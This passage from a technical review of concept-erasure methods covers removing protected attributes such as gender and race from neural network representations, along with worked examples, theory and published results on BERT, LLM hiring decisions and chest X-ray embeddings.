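A related result shows that if the two groups are equally large and no cut-off rule predicts group membership with accuracy more than ε above 50%, the groups' rates of yes and no differ by at most 4ε in total. In the example, the best rule is 75% accurate, so ε is ¼ and the limit is 1. The example reaches this limit because the rates of yes and of no each differ by ½.

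With more than two labels, a linear classifier can leak everything. Take the two-unit example with group A at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and group B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and give a softmax classifier one label for each quadrant. The weights for the four labels are

α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1).

For the person at (1, 1), the labels' scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the classifier gives the correct quadrant a probability of 99.5%. Every quadrant contains only one group, so the predicted label identifies everyone's group. The scores themselves are linear and have equal group means, but group information leaks when the classifier turns them into probabilities or picks the highest one.

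The team tested this on BERT representations of biographies, after removing gender with R-LACE. Classifiers trained to distinguish 15 random pairs of professions revealed little about gender through their predictions. The team then deliberately trained classifiers to leak gender, using four to eight labels that did not stand for professions, and these recovered almost all the gender information. A linear layer with several outputs can therefore undo the protection, but an ordinary profession classifier may leak much less.

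### Linear erasure on a longer list of features

One remedy is to add nonlinear features, such as squares and products of units, and apply linear erasure to the longer list. Squaring the four corrected values gives 1 and 1 in group A, and 4 and 4 in group B. This turns the difference in spread into a difference in means, which linear erasure can remove.

Such lists soon become too long to write out. A kernel avoids the problem by computing a similarity between two representations that equals the dot product of their feature lists. The Gaussian kernel, for example, corresponds to an infinitely long list.

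Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues ran R-LACE's game between a predictor and a projection in spaces of this kind, which they approximated with 1,024 features. They then had to convert the results back to ordinary word vectors, which in general can't be done exactly. In the example, erasure would replace everyone's square with the average, 2.5. The person at 2 would then have the features 2 and 2.5, but no number has those features, because the square of 2 is 4. They therefore trained a neural network to find vectors whose features came as close as possible to the erased ones.

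Before erasure, predictors with every kernel identified gender with more than 99% accuracy. Afterward, a predictor with the same kernel as the eraser reached between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. Predictors with other kernels mostly did far better. For example, when the eraser used a polynomial kernel, a predictor with the same kernel reached 59%, but a polynomial predictor with different settings reached 98%. The small neural network reached 97% whatever kernel the eraser used.

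In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain that linear erasure in a feature space protects only against linear predictors in that space. In the example, the cleaned lists are (−1, 2.5), (1, 2.5), (−2, 2.5) and (2, 2.5), and an attacker can recover the group by squaring the first entry.

The kernelized method did little harm to other information. Profession accuracy on the BERT biographies fell only from 76.93% to 74.19%. But the method protected against only one kernel, so this result is weak evidence of how much accuracy would fall if gender were removed entirely.

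*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with features built from randomly chosen cosines. It keeps a running average of these features for each group, finds the directions in which the averages differ and projects them out. Later layers receive the cleaned features, so the method doesn't need to map them back to the original space. It can also remove group differences in other statistics, such as the features' covariances. Once the projection is fixed, applying it to a new person doesn't require knowing their protected attribute.

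In theory, this makes the groups' averages of the chosen statistics equal. Full independence from the attribute requires one of two stronger assumptions. The first is that every group's representations are linear transformations, plus a constant, of the same hidden vector, which is independent of the group. The second is that the chosen statistics are rich enough to identify the whole distribution of the cleaned features. Without either, an attacker can still compute new nonlinear features from the cleaned ones, as in the example with squares.

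With KINDER, profession accuracy on the biographies rose from 80.9% to 81.9%, which is encouraging for usefulness. However, the main results compare performance between groups and do not measure how well an attacker could recover a protected attribute such as gender.

### Matching whole distributions

If two groups' representations have the same distribution, no model, linear or nonlinear, can tell the groups apart. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* presents LEOPARD, which searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' distributions match as closely as possible.

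The measure of mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy. It takes the average similarity of people within group A, adds the average similarity within group B, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the four corrected values, treated as the whole population and with a kernel width of 1, it is

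0.568 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.309 = 0.45,

so it detects a difference that the means don't show.

However, LEOPARD can only choose which directions to keep. With a single unit, it can either leave the four values unchanged or set them all to zero. Real layers have more directions to choose from, but if information is spread nonlinearly over many of them, the projection still has to discard most of those directions.

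The best version applies linear erasure and then density matching. On the BERT biographies, a nonlinear probe's accuracy for gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9% when the projection kept 150 of 768 dimensions. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy to 54.1%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, but it also lowered profession accuracy to 54.1%.

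The method did worse on tweets. When it kept 15 dimensions, a probe could still identify the author's dialect, a stand-in for race, with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two earlier methods that erase with nonlinear networks lowered the probe's dialect accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues also replace the projection with a trained network called an encoder. Their method, Obliviator, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether any smooth function of the representation covaries with a function of the attribute. In the four-person example, the corrected value has a covariance of 0 with membership in group B, but its square has a covariance of 0.75. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

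The restriction to smooth functions is necessary because the data are finite. A jagged enough function could assign every person in a sample to the right group even if the groups' true distributions were identical.

Obliviator works in rounds, each with two steps:

1. Train an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute, while keeping a high HSIC between its output and the information worth preserving.
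2. Choose functions of the output that contain as much of that useful information as possible and have zero covariance with the attribute. Their values are the input for the next round.

Akbari and colleagues aim to preserve information about the original representation, the input to the current round and, if available, the task labels. They train over several rounds because a single round would tend to lose weak but useful signals. The second step strengthens those signals before the next encoder discards information.

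In the Obliviator paper's tests on biographies and tweets, the method brought nonlinear probes close to chance. On versions of BERT fine-tuned for the task, the best rival method left the probes 12 to 14 points above chance. The loss in task accuracy depended on which network produced the representations. When Obliviator had the profession labels, it erased gender from the representations of the language model DeepSeek with only a mild loss in profession accuracy. The larger losses with BERT are therefore partly due to how BERT mixes gender and profession information, and not only to the link between the two in the data.

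The team also found that erasing dialect reduced sentiment accuracy more when they made one dialect more common among happy tweets and the other among sad ones. A skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how the representation depends on the attribute.

Obliviator does not guarantee that the finished encoder's output is independent of the protected attribute. An HSIC of zero would mean independence, but the method estimates HSIC from a sample, and training may stop before the estimate reaches zero. Obliviator's output may also have a different number of dimensions from its input, in which case the network's next layer cannot accept it (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026, *MANCE*).

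### Small steps among the neighbors

MANCE edits each representation a little at a time and keeps its dimensions. The idea behind it is that real representations occupy only a thin, curved region of the space, called a manifold, and that edits which stay in this region do less damage. The method repeats four steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the attribute from the current representations.
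2. For each representation, find the direction in which the network's prediction changes fastest.
3. Look up the nearest neighbors among the original representations, find the main directions in which they vary, and discard the part of the edit that lies outside those directions.
4. Move the representation along what remains, by at most a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbors.

The prediction network must be retrained regularly (here, every eight rounds) because an edit that stops the old network from predicting the attribute may leave information that a retrained one can use. The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most.

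Avitan and colleagues tested it on 13 language models, with three attributes for each. They measured leakage as a new network's accuracy at predicting the attribute minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common group, and they limited how much accuracy a second task could lose. With a limit of 3 points, LEACE left an average leakage of 18.6 points. MANCE++ left an average of 0.0, and its leakage was within half a point of zero in 32 of the 39 cases. For gender, the second task was predicting profession, which is strongly correlated with gender. With a limit of 5 points on that task, MANCE++ brought gender leakage within half a point of zero for 12 of the 13 models.

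A version that could move in any direction left 9.8 points. This supports staying near real representations, but that version also used the same step setting for everyone instead of adjusting it to the neighbors' distance, which could also explain the difference.

Several features of the test favor MANCE++. The team measured leakage on the test data after each round and reported the best round within the limit, so the result is probably better than it would be on new data. The attacking networks were also small, with 128 hidden units, and were trained for at most 200 steps. In the language model tests, they were trained on 7,200 examples.

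They had only 1,200 face images from CelebA, and LEACE appeared to leave just 4 to 7 points there. On the same dataset, the attackers used by He and colleagues reached an AUROC of at least 0.863 after LEACE. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a network trained on so few images could easily miss information that a better-trained one would find.

The comparison with Obliviator is hard to interpret because two of the paper's tables give different results for the 1-point limit. Obliviator stays within the limit in 13 of 39 cases in one table, with no leakage, and in all 39 in the other, with an average leakage of 4.3 points. Avitan and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for MANCE and describe their leakage figures as measurements with one fixed type of probe.

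### Keeping everything except the attribute

For the four corrected values, −1, 1, −2 and 2, the sign is the best thing to keep. Each group has one negative and one positive value, so the sign gives no information about the group. The sign and the group together determine each value exactly, because the size is 1 for A and 2 for B.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, turn this idea into a training method. An encoder e converts a representation x into a code. A decoder d receives the code and the true attribute Z, and tries to reconstruct x. Training reduces

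average of ‖x − d(e(x), Z)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), Z).

The first term rewards a code that contains the information the decoder cannot get from the attribute. The second penalizes any dependence between the code and the attribute, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The encoder never receives the attribute, so it can encode data from new people without their attribute values.

If reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, no model can recover the attribute from the code. Simai and colleagues also prove that the code then contains as much information about x as any independent code could. Training may not reach this ideal. For imperfect reconstruction, they prove that a small error means a small loss of the other information, but this result does not limit how much of the attribute leaks.

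The theory also assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the attribute. This holds in the four-person example, where the sign is unrelated to the group, but not in the biographies, where some professions are more common among women than men. The team's simulations suggest that the harm is small when the dependence is small.

The decoder can map the codes back to the original space. Decoding every code as if it came from group A would give −1, 1, −1 and 1. These values depend only on the code, so they contain no more information about the group than the code does, and a later layer could take them as input.

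### What perfect removal must cost

Perfect erasure has an unavoidable cost, which information theory can measure in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Write X for the representation, K for a code made from it, and Z for the attribute. I(X; K) is the number of bits that the code reveals about the representation, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the representation that remains once the attribute is known. If the code is independent of the attribute, then

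I(X; K) ≤ I(X, Z; K) = I(Z; K) + I(X; K | Z) ≤ 0 + H(X | Z).

The first inequality holds because a code contains at least as much information about two variables together as about either one alone. The equality splits this total into the code's information about the attribute, which is zero, and its information about the representation given the attribute. The second term can't exceed the uncertainty that remains about the representation once the attribute is known.

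The four corrected values are all different, so identifying one takes two bits. Knowing the group leaves one bit of uncertainty, which the sign resolves. A code that completely hides the group can carry at most this one bit of information about the value.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues study limits of this kind in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), and Mogharabin and colleagues acknowledge that KINDER cannot overcome them. The same argument also applies to a task label. If the attribute almost determines the label, a code independent of the attribute can contain almost no information about the label.

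Losses in practice can be much larger than the unavoidable ones. The table gives classifier accuracy on the BERT biographies after erasure. Always guessing the most common answer is 53.5% accurate for gender and 33.5% for profession. The two sources used different classifiers, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Method | Gender | Profession | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
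| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Autoencoder, without profession labels | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

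The autoencoder also did better on representations from three other language models, though it did not always remove gender as thoroughly. For LLaMA, it kept profession accuracy at about 81%, compared with 66% to 74% for Obliviator. But at that setting, a classifier could still predict gender with about 63% accuracy.

On BERT, Obliviator and the autoencoder left gender about equally hard to predict, but without profession labels the autoencoder kept 18 more points of profession accuracy than Obliviator. Much of the accuracy loss from Obliviator could therefore have been avoided while hiding gender about equally well.

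## Correcting one layer or every layer

A correction at one layer would hold for the rest of the network under two conditions. The corrected representation h would have to be fully independent of the attribute Z, and everything that reaches the output would have to pass through h. The output is then some function g(h), and for any set S of possible outputs,

P(g(h) in S | Z) = P(h in g⁻¹(S) | Z) = P(h in g⁻¹(S)),

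where g⁻¹(S) is the set of representations that g sends into S. The right-hand side doesn't involve Z, so no later layer could recover the attribute.

Linear removal doesn't meet the first condition because it equalizes only the groups' means, and a ReLU can turn a remaining difference in spread into a difference in means. Many modern networks don't meet the second because they have more routes to the output than a simple chain of layers.

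### Routes around a corrected layer

One such route is the skip connection, which adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Suppose a block passes on the four people's values of 1, 3, 3 and 7 unchanged, and residualization turns its output into −1, 1, −2 and 2. The skip connection then adds the original values, which gives 0, 4, 1 and 9. Group A now averages 2 and group B averages 5, so the original gap of 3 has returned. Correcting the sum instead of the block's output removes this gap.

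In transformers, the networks behind most language models, attention layers can also bring back a group difference that a correction removed. A transformer keeps a separate representation for every position in the input, such as a word or a patch of an image, and its attention layers let each position take a weighted average of the others. Suppose four texts each contain a name and a pronoun, and a unit has the values 1, 3, 3 and 7 at both positions. The first two texts belong to one group and the last two to another, so the group means are 2 and 5. If a correction subtracts these means only at the pronoun, an attention layer that averages the two positions equally outputs 0, 2, 0.5 and 4.5. The group means are now 1 and 2.5, so the gap between them is half its original size.

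Correcting every position can still fail if the eraser was fitted to the average over positions. Suppose a unit is 1 at the first position and −1 at the second for everyone in group A, and the reverse for everyone in group B. The average is zero for everyone, so the eraser removes nothing. An attention layer that gives the first position a weight of ¾ and the second ¼ then outputs 0.5 for group A and −0.5 for group B, which separates the groups even without a ReLU.

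Normalization can also bring the attribute back. Transformers regularly rescale each representation, often by dividing all its units by their root mean square. Suppose a layer has two units. After correction, the first is −1 and 1 for the two people in group A and −2 and 2 for the two in group B, while the second is 1 for everyone. The root mean square is then 1 for both people in group A and 1.58 for both in group B. Dividing by it leaves the second unit at 1 in group A but lowers it to 0.63 in group B, so a unit that contained no information now identifies each person's group.

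### Amnesic probing

This matters for decisions only if the network uses the attribute. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties, such as parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), by removing them from its representations with INLP and measuring how much worse it became at predicting words.

A drop in accuracy could just mean that the edit damaged the representation, so the experiment included two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the network the true value of the removed property and retrained its final step. If accuracy then recovers, the missing property probably caused the drop.

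A linear probe could find the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing. Yet removing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while the random control lowered it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy had practically no correlation with how much removing the property lowered prediction accuracy. Kim and colleagues later found the same mismatch for sex and heart failure in chest X-rays.

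The size of these effects was less trustworthy. To remove syntactic dependencies (how each word relates to the others in its sentence), INLP deleted 738 directions from a layer with 768 units. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with methods that alter the layer less. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each kind of removal.

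| Removal | Dependencies | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, as many directions as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so its results are not evidence that BERT uses them. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than their random controls in every case, so BERT seems to use all three. But removing the dependencies with LEACE lowers accuracy by 7 points rather than 85.

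### How quickly a removed property returns

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from a single BERT layer and trained probes on the layers after it. The probes' accuracy fell by only 6 to 13 points when they removed coarse parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, but by 17 to 46 points when they removed them from the upper layers.

These figures are for text in which the word was visible to BERT. When the word was hidden, so that BERT had to infer it from context, the pattern reversed. After removal from the second layer, no probe on a later layer scored above 42.1%, compared with 31.8% for guessing. This is probably because a visible word largely determines its part of speech, so later layers can recover it. Similarly, if an eraser removes gender but leaves enough information to identify a name, later layers could infer gender from the name.

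Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, followed an erased property through every later layer. The property, how widely a galaxy's light is spread, is not a protected attribute, but they erased it with ordinary LEACE, applied after the first of the network's twelve blocks. On galaxies they had not used for fitting, the share of the property's variation that a linear probe could explain fell from 0.903 to zero. After the next attention layer, it had risen to 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited network.

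The eraser was fitted to the average over up to 585 positions and then applied at each one, so its guarantee didn't cover the individual positions. Attention may have used the differences between them, as in the example with weights of ¾ and ¼, but the measurements can't show whether the network rebuilt the property this way or another.

An edit at one layer can harm the network's task without hiding the erased property. Here the task was to estimate redshift, a measure of distance, and the edit lowered the score of a redshift probe on the final layer from 0.918 to 0.865. A control eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it only to 0.908. The erased property was still almost as easy to read from the final layer, at 0.913 compared with 0.936 before the edit.

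Networks can also compensate for damage more generally. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer of a language model can cause another to make up for it. This happens partly because removing a component often makes a representation shorter, and normalization then enlarges what remains. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), this rescaling alone made up for about 30% of the direct effect of a disabled attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. These experiments disabled parts of the network rather than erasing attributes, so they show only that such compensation is possible.

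Further training can also restore a removed attribute. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), researchers deleted the neurons most associated with locations from a small language model. After retraining, the concept returned in the later layers and in middle layers where it had previously been weaker. A team that fine-tunes a corrected network therefore has to test it again.

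### Concept scrubbing

If a property can return after one layer, the obvious response is to erase it at every layer. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing and does it in order:

1. Run the training data up to the first layer and fit an eraser there.
2. Apply the eraser and pass the erased representations to the next layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to what that layer produces.
4. Continue to the last layer, then keep all the erasers in place for new inputs.

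Each eraser changes the data that the next one receives. Fitting all the erasers on the original network is simpler, but they can fail when switched on together. Suppose the four values pass through two layers, and the second applies a ReLU with a weight of 1. In the original network, both layers output 1 and 3 for group A and 3 and 7 for group B, so residualization would subtract the group means, 2 and 5, at each layer. Once the first correction is on, the second layer outputs 0 and 1 for group A and 0 and 2 for group B. Subtracting 2 and 5 from these gives −2, −1, −5 and −3. The group means are then −1.5 and −4, a gap of 2.5 in the opposite direction. If the second correction were fitted with the first one on, it would subtract 0.5 and 1, and the means would match.

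Scrubbing doesn't make the network independent of the attribute. Each eraser guarantees linear guardedness only where it is applied. Inside the next block, a ReLU can make the attribute linearly predictable again, and the block's remaining weights can use it before the next eraser removes it.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from three LLaMA and four Pythia language models, with up to 30 billion parameters. They fitted the erasers on about 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested the models on another 4 million. They placed each eraser at the input of a transformer block, just after normalization, so that normalization could not immediately undo the erasure.

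The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last row is the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency, without context.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
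| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 to 2.93 bits, while removing the same number of random directions at every layer raised it by at most 0.09 bits. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

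That is probably right, but the table exaggerates the effect. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. That predictor uses no part-of-speech information from the context, so some of the increase must come from other damage to the representations. The random control doesn't rule this out, because it matches LEACE in the number of directions removed but not in the size of the change. A random direction usually contains much less of a layer's variance than one that separates nouns from verbs.

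Part of speech is not a protected attribute, and predicting the next word usually depends far more on grammar than on anyone's race or sex. Scrubbing a protected attribute might therefore harm prediction much less. The experiment also did not test whether decisions would become less biased. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on narrower concepts.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used scrubbing to remove syntax from a translation network. Word-for-word translation, which doesn't need syntax, became only slightly worse, so scrubbing seems to have done little collateral damage. The paper also concludes that nonlinear traces of syntax were negligible, but part of its evidence comes from linear probes, which can't detect such traces.

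### Race and gender in hiring decisions

The most relevant test of editing every layer involves hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the names and pronouns that signaled race and gender. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompts also described a real company and its culture, the models favored Black over White candidates and women over men.

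The models' written reasoning did not reveal this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which one commercial model's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

For four models with public weights, they edited the representations at every layer and every position. At each layer, they took the difference between the groups' mean representations, divided each unit's difference by that unit's standard deviation, and rescaled the result to a direction u of length one. They then replaced each representation v with

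v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. They did this for race and gender together. The directions came from a separate set of artificial decision scenarios, so applying the edit didn't require anyone to know a candidate's race or gender.

Using the midpoint was important because removing the component along u, which sets it to zero, worked for two of the models but left the two Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. If both groups' averages along u are far from zero, setting the component to zero moves every representation a long way, and does so again at each layer.

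This edit is not exact linear erasure. Suppose the groups' means differ by (2, 1) and the two units have standard deviations of 1 and 2. Then u points along (2, 0.5), and removing it leaves a gap of (−0.12, 0.47) between the means. The procedure, as described, also does not refit later layers on edited input. The evidence for the edit is therefore its effect on decisions.

The table shows that effect when the prompt described the company Meta. The gaps are differences in interview rates, in percentage points, averaged over four anti-discrimination instructions. The favored group is in brackets. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

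| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 (Black) | 0.6 (White) | 6.8 (women) | 2.4 (women) | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 (Black) | 0.5 (White) | 0.3 (women) | 0.5 (men) | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 (Black) | 0.5 (Black) | 2.0 (women) | 1.1 (women) | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 (Black) | 0.2 (Black) | 2.6 (women) | 0.7 (women) | −3.71 |

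The race gaps almost vanished, and three of the four models lost little general ability. With a different company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, race gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points also shrank to 0.6 points or less.

In another test, the résumés had no names and indicated race only through membership of a college's alumni network, so deleting names could not have reduced the bias. Before the edit, all four models favored alumni of two historically Black colleges, by 2.3 to 7.6 points. Afterward, no gap was larger than 2.1 points, although in Gemma-3 12B the remaining gap favored alumni of the two mostly White colleges.

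Some failures don't show up in the averages. Under one of the four instructions, Gemma-3 12B's gap in favor of women grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points. This could be noise, since each rate is based on only about 220 assessments, but a small average gap doesn't guarantee a small gap for every prompt.

The edit also changed the overall interview rate, in different directions for different models. In Mistral, the rate for Black candidates fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, while the rate for White candidates barely changed, from 33.9% to 33.2%. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose to about 67%, from 58.6% for Black candidates and 48.3% for White candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of the bias. That explanation fits Mistral, but in Gemma-3 12B the rate rose for both groups. An employer using the edit would need to check the overall interview rate as well as the gap between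 groups.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found the same preference for women in five models that assessed Japanese résumés, and the preference persisted when the prompt told the models to ignore names and gender. The study did not repeat the internal edit, so it supports the finding of bias but does not show whether the edit works.

Earlier results from a similar edit were weaker. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found a set of directions for race in a small Gemma model that made university admissions decisions. Editing those directions in hiring decisions reduced a measure of bias by 63%, but the approach largely failed to transfer between settings in LLaMA 3.2, and they concluded that race representations are specific to the task. Karvonen and Marks got much better transfer, but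 they used larger models, found the directions in a different way, and edited every layer. They did not compare this with editing a single layer, so it is unclear from their results how much the extra layers helped.

### Few layers or many

Researchers disagree about which layers to edit. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) edits layers 21 to 29 of the 32 in LLaMA 7B, because stereotypes affected those layers most. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) finds most gender-related neurons in the early layers of two newer models. But with another selection method, the same study placed 41.9% of such neurons in layers 16 to 25 of one of those models. The result evidently depends on the selection method, so a map of where an attribute is encoded is not enough to choose a layer.

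Editing a single well-chosen layer can change a model's decisions. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), removing one gender direction at layer 16 lowered the share of nurses that a model identified as female from 65% to 30%. The paper calls the effect partial because the share did not reach zero, but zero is a strange target for a model that is supposed to ignore gender. For pilots, the share fell from 45% to 30%, further from an even split. Setting the component to zero may have pushed the model toward "male" instead of making it neutral, a problem that using a midpoint avoids.

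Correcting more layers leaves fewer ways for a removed attribute to return, but it can also change the model's output much more. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) measured this for a direction that a language model's representations share and every layer helps maintain. After removal at layer 6, the direction returned to its normal strength by layers 26 to 30. Removing it at all the measured layers from the sixth onward prevented its return, but changed the model's word predictions about 8.4 times as much as removing it at layer 10 alone. This direction is unusually important to the model, so the ratio for race or sex could be much lower.

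Extra edits can also work against each other. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) reports that in a video generator, editing the two best layers together worked no better than editing only the best one, because the edits interfered. Similarly, correcting every block of Shah and colleagues' skin-lesion network worked worse than correcting it once before the output.

How many layers to correct depends on the purpose of the correction. If a hospital releases only the final embeddings, one eraser applied to them is enough for the linear guarantee. If the network makes the decision, a late edit leaves fewer layers in which the attribute can return, but earlier layers may already have used it. A sensible procedure is to start with one late edit, test the network's decisions on new people, and add earlier edits only while they reduce the bias by more than they harm the task. Probes alone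 aren't enough to decide when to stop because, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) points out, even a successful linear erasure doesn't show that the decision has stopped depending on the erased cue.

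## When the attribute is correlated with the task

Most of the corrections covered so far aim to equalize group means over the whole population. This causes problems when the attribute is correlated with the task label. For example, a chest tube is a common treatment for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so a patient's diagnosis is already a good predictor of whether they have a tube.

He and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning a sensitive attribute from shared embeddings. *Imputation* uses only the attribute's association with the task label. *Conditional leakage* is what the embeddings reveal about the attribute among people who have the same label. A hospital that shares embeddings for diagnosing pneumothorax has to accept imputation, because any useful diagnosis makes it possible. It can hope to prevent conditional leakage, but giving each attribute group the same mean embedding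 over the whole population doesn't do so.

### Two targets that exclude each other

Let x be the representation, Z the attribute and Y the task label, with Z and Y both coded 0 or 1. A share q of people have the disease (Y = 1). The attribute is present in a share ρ₁ of people with the disease and ρ₀ of people without it. The mean representations of these two label groups are μ₁ and μ₀, and the covariances between x and Z inside them are c₁ and c₀. The law of total covariance splits the covariance over everyone into a part within the label groups and a part between them:

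Cov(x, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The last term is the part due to the diagnosis. It is zero only if the attribute is equally common in both label groups or the two groups have the same mean representation. In the second case, no linear model can learn anything about the disease.

Linear erasure and residualization set the left-hand side to zero. If the last term isn't zero, the first two must cancel it, so c₀ and c₁ can't both be zero. A linear model can then learn something about the attribute among people with the same diagnosis. If c₀ and c₁ are both zero but the last term isn't, the groups' overall means must differ.

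In the four-person example, suppose again that everyone except the A person at 1 has the disease. After residualization, the A person with the disease is at 1 and the two B people average 0. In the formula, qc₁ is −1/6 and the last term is 1/6, so they cancel.

The conflict remains even if a nonlinear method makes the representation fully independent of the attribute. Suppose a score computed from this representation is also independent of the attribute given the diagnosis. Each group's scores are then a mixture of the same two distributions, one for sick people and one for healthy people. Full independence requires these mixtures to match across groups. If the disease is more common in one group, they can match only if the two distributions are identical, which makes the score useless for diagnosis.

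When the attribute and the task are not associated, the two targets are compatible, but neither implies the other. If half of each group is sick, and group B averages 1 higher than group A among sick people and 1 lower among healthy people, the overall means are equal, so LEACE would change nothing.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues studied a realistic case with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. A tube is visible in 1,423 images, and 88% of these also show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest.

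Take any linear score for pneumothorax, and suppose that the disease raises it by d on average, with or without a tube. If healthy patients average m₁ with a tube and m₀ without one, the overall averages are m₁ + 0.88d and m₀ + 0.11d. Making these equal requires

m₁ − m₀ = −0.77d.

Patients with a tube must therefore score 0.77d below other patients with the same diagnosis. A patient whose pneumothorax has been treated with a tube then scores only 0.23d above a patient with neither, so the two are easily confused.

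For example, suppose an idealized layer has two units. The first, Y, is 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, and the second, Z, is 1 for patients with a tube and 0 otherwise. LEACE removes one direction, leaving only Y − 0.77Z. This value is 0 for patients with neither, 1 for a pneumothorax without a tube, 0.23 for a pneumothorax with a tube, and −0.77 for a tube alone. It averages 0.11 both for patients with a tube and for those without, as linear guardedness requires. But the four values are all different, so the remaining number still determines each patient's diagnosis and tube status.

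Real embeddings are noisier. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO embeddings of patients whose images were not used to fit the erasers. Each attacker is the better of a logistic regression and a small neural network. In the last column, the attacker is also given the diagnosis, and the AUROC compares only patients with the same diagnosis.

| Embeddings | Diagnosis, linear probe | Diagnosis, neural network | Tube, all patients | Tube, same diagnosis |
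|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.804 | 0.771 |
| Task-conditional LEACE | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.767 |

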